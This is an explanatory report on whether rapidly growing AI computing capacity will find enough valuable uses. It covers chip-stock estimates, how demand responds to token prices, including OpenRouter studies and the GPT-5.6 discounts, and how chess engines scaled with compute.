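# Whether there are enough valuable uses for rapidly growing AI computing capacity

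## What the question asks and how fast capacity is growing

Compute is the computing capacity that companies and researchers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It consists mostly of specialised chips in large data centres, and the industry measures it in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Such rapid growth raises the question of whether there are enough valuable uses for the added capacity.

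### How models use compute

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. To train a model, chips run it on huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, the highest figure in a chart of notable models by the statistics publisher Our World in Data. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Developing a model also takes computation beyond the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research.

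Inference is the computation that runs a trained model to respond to a request. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and suppliers charge per token. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they must fetch the model's weights and the stored results from memory again. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decoding.

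This affects estimates of capacity in two ways. First, operators can serve many users with one fetch of the weights, so a busy machine produces tokens far more cheaply than a nearly idle one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated this effect for Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with public weights, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. In its idealised calculation, output per rack rose with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870, then levelled off as the chips' arithmetic speed became the limit. Second, capacity depends on the length of the input, which varies with the kind of work. The most recent Nvidia systems sold by the end of 2025 could together deliver about 20 billion output tokens a second if each request carried 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if it carried 128,000. Long inputs are typical of agents, programs in which a model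 works through many steps towards a goal.

Users can also run more inference on a single task by letting the model reason for longer, try repeatedly or work as several agents. Because of this extra inference, usually called test-time compute, the number of tasks in the world doesn't set a fixed limit on how much compute they can use.

### Three questions that are often run together

"Are there enough uses for all this compute?" can mean at least three things. Someone may be asking whether the chips will stay busy, whether buyers will pay enough to cover what the chips cost, or whether the work will be valuable to society.

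Suppose a company sets an agent to summarise every internal email, and no employee opens the summaries. The work keeps chips busy but is worthless, and if the company pays a flat subscription, its fee may not cover the cost of the computation. Suppose also that a university group could use a large cluster for a year to search for drugs against a disease that mostly affects poor countries. The benefit might be many times the cost of the chips, but the patients cannot pay and the group has no budget, so the search never runs and would not count as demand if demand were measured only by revenue.

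Keeping chips busy is the easiest of these tests to pass. A company that has already bought its chips does better to rent them out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep than to leave them idle, so data centres can be full even when their owners lose heavily on the original investment. Absorbing capacity, as this report uses the term, is harder because it requires using the capacity on work whose value covers the cost of supplying it. Any claim about absorption also needs to be specific about whether that value is to the buyer or to society.

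### The size of the stock

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

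Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to start running after they are sold. About 16 million were running at that date if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The stock had tripled during the year.

Using more recent figures on sales, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in the November *Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew at about sixfold a year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

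Sales and the total stock of chips can grow at different rates. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of them were new that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million more, bringing the total to about 53 million, or 2.7 times the previous year's stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar measurement, with compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. It also found that capacity for inference by agents had grown faster, by 4.6 times. This is likely because agents' long inputs depend heavily on memory, and memory speed has been growing faster than arithmetic speed. So the claim that the world's capacity to run AI models is more than tripling each year holds for agents' work, but the chips' combined rated speed is now growing somewhat more slowly.

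All these numbers are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. They are based on the chips' specified performance, which real workloads seldom reach. They cover only the largest chip designers and don't account for retired chips, though old chips make up little of the total because sales are growing so fast.

### Who uses it

The public face of AI is a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, often called frontier labs. They do not use most of the world's AI compute, or did not at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five largest American developers are these:

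| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central figures add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the stock if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five together probably had less than half. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips between its lab and the rest of its business.

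Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remainder. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent much of it out, so ownership figures give little information about who uses it. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes companies paying to use Google's own models. Other likely users are smaller developers, firms that run models with freely downloadable weights, and people working on images, audio, robotics or biology. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements a person sees, are another large use. Outside estimates gave them about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. They keep chips busy and earn a great deal of money, but people have long disputed their worth to society, which is a good reason to keep the three questions separate.

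AI labs use much of their compute for work that does not serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Labs recover the cost of such work only if later models earn enough, so a lab's full use of its chips is weak evidence that buyers will cover their cost.

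The labs' share of the world's AI computing power is rising. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and because the chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow no faster than the total, and to keep quadrupling they would need total investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI judges this feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

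The supply of computing capacity depends on expected demand, because companies order chips when they or their investors expect revenue. If the uses disappoint, growth will probably slow after a period of losses, and there may never be a vast surplus of idle machines.

### Why efficiency counts as capacity

What matters to a user is the amount of work that gets done, and this depends on more than the number of chips. For a given period it is roughly

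*tasks completed = spending on compute × operations per dollar ÷ operations per task.*

Better chips raise the middle term. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a dollar bought about a quarter more compute each year. Epoch AI uses a similar figure, 30%. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth, at the lower end of the two- to threefold range that Epoch AI considers likely for 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier and similar forecast, predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher chip production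 a factor of 1.65. The tripling in 2025 was faster than that forecast.

More efficient models lower the last term. A developer may train a smaller model to do what once took a large one, or find a more efficient way to run the same model. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises output from the same chips by a factor of 1.6 to 2. If a year's improvements halved the operations per task, the 2.2-fold growth above would become 4.4-fold growth in completed tasks.

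The gains have been much larger when measured by price. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Multiplying the chip stock by these factors would overstate the growth in capacity, because they already include the effect of cheaper chips. They also describe the cost of matching an older model, whereas many users switch to the newest model as soon as it appears and pay for the extra computing it uses. Effective capacity has grown very quickly for tasks that models could already do a few years ago. For the hardest tasks, which only the latest models can do, it has grown at a rate much closer to that of the hardware.

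Efficiency gains can also leave a newly bought data centre with spare capacity. If each task needs half the compute, the existing tasks fill only half as many chips, and the rest stand idle unless users find more uses for them. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

### The two positions

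Some people expect valuable uses for AI compute to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. They argue that cheaper compute keeps making new tasks practical and that research in particular has no natural end. They also point to demand for tokens, which appears to be growing about tenfold a year, much faster than the capacity to produce them. Others expect the returns to fade because they think the best uses come first, more computation on the same problem soon adds almost nothing, and results come to depend on bottlenecks such as laboratory experiments, data or human checking, which do not triple every year. Almost everyone agrees that some AI compute is used well today. They disagree about whether the next tenfold increase will be worth nearly as much per chip as current use, or at least enough to cover the falling cost per chip.

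## How buyers respond when compute gets cheaper

Whether buyers will pay enough for the next tenfold increase in capacity depends partly on how much more they buy when the price drops. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on tokens and the price halves. If it goes on buying the same number, its bill falls to $50. If it buys twice as many, the bill stays at $100, and if it buys four times as many, the bill doubles. Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, which Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, define in the standard way as

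*e = −(p ÷ Q) × (dQ ÷ dp)*

where p is the price and Q is the quantity that buyers want at that price. The minus sign makes the figure positive, since buyers normally want more at a lower price. In the example the elasticities are zero, one and two. When demand is elastic (e above one), total spending rises as the price falls. When it is inelastic (e below one), total spending falls.

### The price that clears the market

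The simplest demand curve has the same elasticity at every price:

*Q = A · p^(−e)*

Here A stands for the size of demand at a fixed price. It grows when more people want to use AI, or want to use it for more things, even though the price has not changed. In the short run the supply of compute is fixed, because new data centres take time to build and owners would rather rent out chips cheaply than leave them idle. The price therefore has to move until buyers want exactly the capacity K that exists. Setting Q equal to K and solving for the price gives

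*p = (A ÷ K)^(1/e)*

and multiplying by K gives the revenue of whoever owns the capacity:

*revenue = A^(1/e) · K^(1 − 1/e)*

If capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, roughly the recent pace for inference, and the demand curve stays the same, the price changes by a factor of 3.4^(−1/e) and revenue by a factor of 3.4^(1 − 1/e), where e is the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 91% before buyers will take the extra capacity, and revenue falls by 71%. With an elasticity of one, revenue stays the same. With an elasticity of two, a 46% price cut is enough, and revenue rises by 84%.

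But demand has grown. If demand at a fixed price grows tenfold, as demand for tokens recently has, while capacity grows 3.4-fold, the price changes by a factor of (10 ÷ 3.4)^(1/e), where e is the elasticity of demand. If e is one, the price rises about 2.9-fold. The table gives each result as a multiple of the previous year's figure.

| Elasticity | Price, demand unchanged | Revenue, demand unchanged | Price, demand up tenfold | Revenue, demand up tenfold |
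|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 8.7 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Inelastic demand magnifies a mismatch in either direction. It makes a glut ruinous for the owners of chips and a shortage very profitable.

The same formula shows how fast demand must grow for owners to recover their costs. A dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, so the hardware cost of a unit of compute falls by about 23%. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and the price is to fall no faster than the hardware cost, A has to grow 3.0-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 2.6-fold if it is one, and 2.0-fold if it is two. If A did not grow at all, the elasticity would have to be about 4.7, so lower prices alone could fill the new capacity profitably only if buyers were extraordinarily responsive to price. These figures count only hardware improvements, and more efficient software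 would change them.

In practice, prices adjust less smoothly than this. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. In an average week, only 3.5% of the paid models changed their list price. A seller that holds its price when demand exceeds capacity has to ration access through usage limits or slower service. Much of the adjustment comes when AI developers release new models that do more for the same money.

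Constant elasticity is also a simplification. One of Hull and Sattath's examples uses the straight-line demand curve Q = 1 + 3(1 − p). Demand is very elastic at a price of one, where the elasticity is three, but the elasticity shrinks as the price falls, reaching one at a price of two thirds. Even at zero, buyers want only four units. If demand for AI has this shape, an elasticity estimated at today's prices will overstate the response to later price cuts.

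### The Jevons effect

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Hull and Sattath, writing about cryptocurrency mining that doubles as useful computation, describe two opposing forces. A better engine needs less coal for the same work, but it also makes the work cheaper, so people want more of it. Coal use rises if demand for the work is elastic, which is called the Jevons effect. If demand is inelastic, coal use falls, though by less than it would if the amount of work stayed the same.

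Suppose a software improvement halves the compute needed for each token, and competition between suppliers halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, buyers want 1.4 times as many tokens, which take 71% of the compute used before. If it is two, they want four times as many tokens, which take twice the compute. In a competitive market where the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, a fall in that cost raises total spending only if the elasticity is greater than one, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*.

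Chips are easier to fill when they become cheaper and each token still needs as much compute as before. Buyers who use more tokens then also use more compute, even if demand is inelastic and total spending falls. Growing use after a price cut therefore doesn't show that buyers will pay for a larger stock of chips.

The effect also depends on suppliers passing their savings on. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so companies other than its developer can sell access to it. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' prices for such models with those of other companies running them. In the median case, the developer charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest alternative. If that alternative's price is close to the cost of running the model, the developer earns a gross margin of 73%. A developer with a margin that wide could cut its price without becoming more efficient,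 and it could also keep the savings from any efficiency gain.

### What the estimates measure

Economists need prices to change for reasons unrelated to product quality in order to estimate an elasticity. This is hard with AI models because better models usually cost more and also attract more use. Across the models on OpenRouter in 2025, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an apparent elasticity of less than 0.1. Because this compares expensive, capable models with cheap, weak ones, it mostly shows that many buyers will pay for quality, not that demand is extremely inelastic.

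Demirer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. They used 32,539 observations, each covering one company's sales of one model on one day. They estimated how the number of tokens sold varied with price, controlling for speed, delay and the length of input each company accepted. The elasticity was 0.55 when they accounted only for differences between days, and 1.08 when they added differences between models. Their preferred estimate, which also controlled for lasting differences between companies and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

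These figures measure the response when one seller cuts its price and its competitors do not. Some of its new customers were already buying the same model elsewhere. If every seller cut its price equally, customers would have no new reason to switch, so the response would be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that market-wide demand is probably inelastic in the short run. They also note that OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers, so part of the measured response may not come from users' decisions. They say a Jevons effect is possible over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

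Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a journal version of the paper in 2026, and its abstract no longer gives an elasticity. They had called their original estimates preliminary, and the elasticity of 1.1 remains unsettled.

Zhang and colleagues used a longer record from the same marketplace, from February 2024 to October 2026, and compared different models instead of different sellers of one model. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median model, though they consider even this figure doubtful. They had hoped to use the release of very cheap models by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 as an outside shock to prices, but other developers barely changed their prices in response. When the researchers applied the same method to 26 different eight-week periods, the result for the DeepSeek period was typical. The method was measuring the ordinary relation between price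 and popularity, which makes demand look less responsive than it is because expensive models have advantages that the data do not record.

An elasticity of 0.7 is also hard to reconcile with profit-seeking, because a seller could raise its price, lose proportionately fewer sales, and earn more revenue while running fewer chips. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried other methods. The response to models' own price changes implied an elasticity of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49, while the observed profit margins implied values from 1.4 to 1.9. All of these estimates include customers switching between models, so total demand should respond less.

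Recent studies of cloud computing, in which companies rent general-purpose machines by the hour, suggest that demand is inelastic. According to Hull and Sattath's survey, one study estimated the elasticity of demand for Amazon's early cloud service at 1.2 in 2013. A more recent study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, with demand slightly elastic in only one category of large customers, and another found about 0.5. None of these studies measured AI compute, and demand for it may respond differently to price, because a language model can use more compute on the same question, while a firm that rents machines to run its payroll has a fairly fixed amount of work to do.

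Estimates from OpenRouter data are more likely to overstate than understate the average buyer's response, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. They can change models by editing one line of code, and large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter's share of language-model inference at just under 1%.

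### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Use of two OpenAI models rose sharply during a sudden, large discount in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range version; and Luna, the cheapest. Terra and Luna were discounted from 27 July to 14 August, while Sol stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, published in August, found that daily use during the discount was 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, but only 1.11 times for Sol.

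OpenRouter's customers got 50% off OpenAI's Terra and Luna models from 27 July. Three days later OpenAI cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, and the 50% discount applied on top. The same list-price cuts took effect at Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026), but only OpenRouter's customers got the further 50% off. The prices they paid can be calculated from the launch prices, which Willison, a software developer, recorded on his weblog.

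| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per million tokens (input / output) | $2.50 / $15 | $1.00 / $6.00 |
| OpenAI's list price from 30 July | $2.00 / $12 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| OpenRouter's price, 30 July to 14 August | $1.00 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.60 |
| Net price cut | 60% | 90% |
| Daily use compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |
| Approximate spending compared with before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
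| Implied elasticity | 1.9 | 1.1 |

For changes this large, dividing one percentage by the other gives a meaningless result (about 14 for Luna). With the constant-elasticity curve, elasticity is the logarithm of the rise in quantity divided by the logarithm of the fall in price, which is ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5 for Terra and ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10 for Luna. The discount was only 50% for the first three days, and averaging over the whole period raises the results slightly, to 2.0 and 1.3. Either way, spending on both models rose, which at first sight looks like a Jevons effect.

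However, much of the added use probably replaced use of other models. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, Willison (2026) describes moving one of his websites from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna because Luna had become cheaper. The switch raised Luna's token count and lowered Gemini's, but it did not necessarily increase the site's total AI use.

OpenRouter reports that Terra and Luna's combined share of its tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals' share. These figures do not show how much of the use was new, because shares add up to 100% and a gain for one model must appear as a loss for others even if every extra token served a new purpose. The number of tokens processed by most rival developers' models still rose during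 the discount.

If three quarters of the extra tokens would otherwise have gone to other models, new use would have raised Luna's total only 4.2-fold and Terra's 2.2-fold, implying elasticities of about 0.6 and 0.8. Luna's elasticity would fall to one if just 30% of its extra tokens had been displaced from other models. Some customers may also have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own service or from Amazon, neither of which offered the additional discount, and OpenRouter's figures don't show how many did.

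Use was higher after the discount ended, which is another reason for caution. On 15 August OpenRouter's prices for Terra and Luna doubled, back to OpenAI's new list prices. Over the next six days, average daily use was 38% higher than during the discount. Use was probably still growing for reasons other than price, since both models were only a few weeks old and developers were still building them into their products. OpenRouter attributed the higher total mostly to a few very large users. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the discount used them again in those six days.

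Comparing Luna with Sol accounts for some of this background growth, because Sol launched on the same day and stayed at full price. But developers may take up a flagship model like Sol faster than a cheap one like Luna, so Luna's use might have grown even at full price while Sol's stayed flat.

Buyers might also have responded more if the discount had lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues found that buyers on OpenRouter change models slowly, making only a third of the adjustment within three weeks. Nineteen days was too short for many firms to test a new model, let alone design a product around it.

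It is also unclear how much of the price cut came from using less compute. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving systems, but also described pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI says, in a passage Willison quotes, that one group of software improvements lowered its serving costs by 20%, far less than the cut in Luna's price. If the rest came out of profit margins, Luna's compute use would have risen almost as fast as the number of tokens it processed. But to the extent that Luna replaced larger models, compute use across the market would have risen much less, or even fallen.

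### Cheaper tokens and new uses

When a price cut leads people to do more of what they already wanted to do, economists call this a movement along the demand curve. A better model or a new product shifts the curve if it makes people want more tokens at the same price. In the formula for the clearing price, the elasticity e determines how much demand changes with price, and A represents shifts in the curve.

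OpenRouter's token volume has grown too fast for falling prices to explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues found that the marketplace's weekly volume grew about 35-fold a year, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year. If lower prices alone had caused the growth, the elasticity would have to be about 2.9, well above any of the estimates. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. Measured against that price, the elasticity would have to be an implausible 19 or so. Some of the growth came from new customers joining OpenRouter, but its token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across its products.

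The price per token can be a poor guide to what buyers are responding to. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But in 2025 the average price paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and ranged between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because buyers used much of the improvement to get better answers rather than to lower their bills.

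Requests have also grown longer. Among programs that write code, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Falling prices may have encouraged developers to let these programs read more files and take more steps, but the models were also improving, which made longer tasks worth attempting. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price, but their estimates ranged from −0.12 to 0.19 depending on the method, so they could not tell whether lower prices had made requests longer. Token counts may also overstate the growth in compute, because models can reuse stored results for text they have already processed. OpenAI charges 90% less for such tokens.

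New models differ in how much they enlarge the market. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily use for 20 days before and after several releases in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its predecessor lost almost as much use as the new model gained, so the new model mostly took over existing work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 gained many users without any visible fall in the use of other leading models. Both were fast and cheap, and one popular coding program offered Grok Code Fast 1 for free. Price probably contributed to this growth, but the comparison cannot rule out the effects of other events around the launches.

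Over several years, growth from lower prices becomes hard to separate from growth from new uses, because lower prices lead people to create new uses. A hospital will not redesign how its doctors read scans because of a three-week discount, but it might if it expects AI to stay cheap. The journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, as quoted by the blogger asator in *KI ist anders*, compares this process with electrification. Factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around electric motors, even after electricity had become affordable. AI needs less new infrastructure, but firms still have to retrain staff and check quality, and outside a few industries the applications they need are at an early stage. The long-run elasticity of demand could therefore be well above the short-run estimates, though nobody has yet measured it.

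For now, owners of compute depend on demand continuing to grow even at a fixed price. If that growth stopped while capacity rose another 3.4-fold, the price of compute would fall by 64%, even with a price elasticity of 1.2, the highest of the cloud estimates. Total revenue would rise by 23%, but the price would have fallen much faster than the hardware cost of each unit of compute. It would no longer cover that cost unless owners had started with very wide margins.

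## What chess and Go engines did with more computing power

Chess and Go programs have used growing amounts of computing power for far longer than language models have. Chess programs date from the 1950s, and a common rating scale shows how much stronger they became with each doubling of compute. Their history also shows what people did with the extra compute after the best programs surpassed every human player.

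### How search turns compute into strength

A chess engine chooses its moves by combining search with evaluation. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the legal moves in a position, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. At the end of each branch it estimates which side has the better position, then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best available move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual shortcut, alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the result. For example, once the engine finds a reply that refutes a move, it need not examine the other replies.

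A faster computer searches further ahead in the same time, but the number of possible positions grows exponentially with depth. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the developers of the free engine Stockfish, shows that Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to search 20 half-moves deep from the starting position and 6.3 million to search 30 deep. The ten extra half-moves therefore took ten times the compute. The much older Stockfish 9 examined 208 million positions to reach a depth of 30, though depths are not strictly comparable between versions because newer ones skip more lines of play.

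Playing strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, A's expected score per game is

*E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))*

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half, as in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25 and the expected score is 0.64, so A should score about 64 points in 100 games. Only differences between ratings matter, and ratings from separate lists are not directly comparable.

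### New software on old computers

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. Hippke ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without a neural network, played slower versions of itself and a series of older engines. He then used old benchmark results to link each search speed to real machines. Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor released in 1994.

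Hippke revised that date a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). The new version compared old machines by how many positions Stockfish could search on them, which is more direct than using their general instruction rates. By this measure, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Contemporary PC engines didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress. The dates are approximate, since Hippke estimates that matching speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few for the oldest machines.

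In the rerun, Hippke started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, where its rating was 3302, and halved its compute twelve times. The first four halvings lowered the rating by a total of 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899. Stockfish needed only about 1/200 of the initial compute to play at Kasparov's level.

AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate three causes of progress: bigger computers, software that is better on any computer, and software better suited to bigger computers. He proposed running a new engine on old hardware to see how little compute it needed to beat an old engine, then running the old engine on new hardware to see how much compute it needed to catch up. If the old engine needed a far larger compute advantage on new hardware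 than on old, much of the apparent software progress would be adaptation to bigger computers. In that case, more compute would have made new kinds of software worthwhile, as well as speeding up the old kind.

Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to modern Stockfish on the same computer, so the match couldn't measure how far apart they were. Comparing two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart gave a clearer result. Version 3 needed 32 times as much compute as version 13 to play equally well. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast in those years, and an eightfold speed-up closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions. That was half of the gap on an independent rating list, or 30% of the larger gap in Stockfish's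 own tests. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the share closed by faster hardware might differ in longer games.

A later comparison in *Useful data* is relevant to Christiano's third cause, adaptation to more compute. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. With equal time, on one set of openings, version 17 led by almost the same number of points at both speeds (165 and 164). The multiple may therefore be larger in one-minute games mostly because each doubling of time improves play less at that speed, rather than because version 17 is better adapted to more compute.

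### What a doubling is worth at the top

Engine developers once expected about 70 Elo points from doubling an engine's speed. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writes that top engines now gain almost nothing. The most systematic measurements are a few years older and show a small but real gain. For rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021), a tester had 11 engines each play a copy of itself that had twice as long per move, on a single processor core. Results for four of them show the pattern:

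| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds | Gain from 2 to 4 | Gain from 4 to 8 | Gain from 8 to 16 | Draws, 8 against 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Doubling an engine's thinking time adds less playing strength the stronger the engine is and the more time it already has. Stockfish 14's uneven results also reflect the noise in matches of a few hundred games.

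Draws explain much of the decline. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and top engines seldom make mistakes serious enough to lose from an even position. Stockfish's documentation gives a nearly 100% chance of a draw when equal opponents are in an exactly level position. Draws also limit the measured gain. If 89.2% of games are drawn, as in Stockfish 14's longest match, a player that won all the remaining games would score only 55.4%, a lead of 38 points. The copy with 16 seconds actually scored 53.4%, winning about 9% of the games and losing 2%, a ratio of more than four to one. Fruit's slower copy won only about 3.5 times as many games as it lost, but it gained 112 points.

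Testers can reveal the difference by starting games from positions where one side already has an advantage. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a widely used collection of such positions, Unbalanced Human Openings, which lowers the draw rate and separates closely matched engines more clearly. Each engine plays both sides of every opening, so neither benefits overall.

The matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 used both balanced and unbalanced openings, with 35,840 pairs of games in each match. In the one-minute games, raising version 14's time allowance from four times version 17's to eight times reduced version 17's lead by 12 points on balanced openings and 42 points on unbalanced ones. But with tied pairs left out and pairs won 2–0 counted double, version 17's advantage fell from about ten to one to about three to one on both sets of openings. The additional compute still produced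 better moves, but they rarely changed the result from an ordinary starting position.

Better software now adds little on ordinary rating lists too. In the longer games of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish's rating rose by 105 points from version 11 to version 12, which added a neural network in 2020. It rose by only 20 points from version 16 (June 2023) to version 18 (January 2026). But Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gains up to 46 points in matches against version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses.

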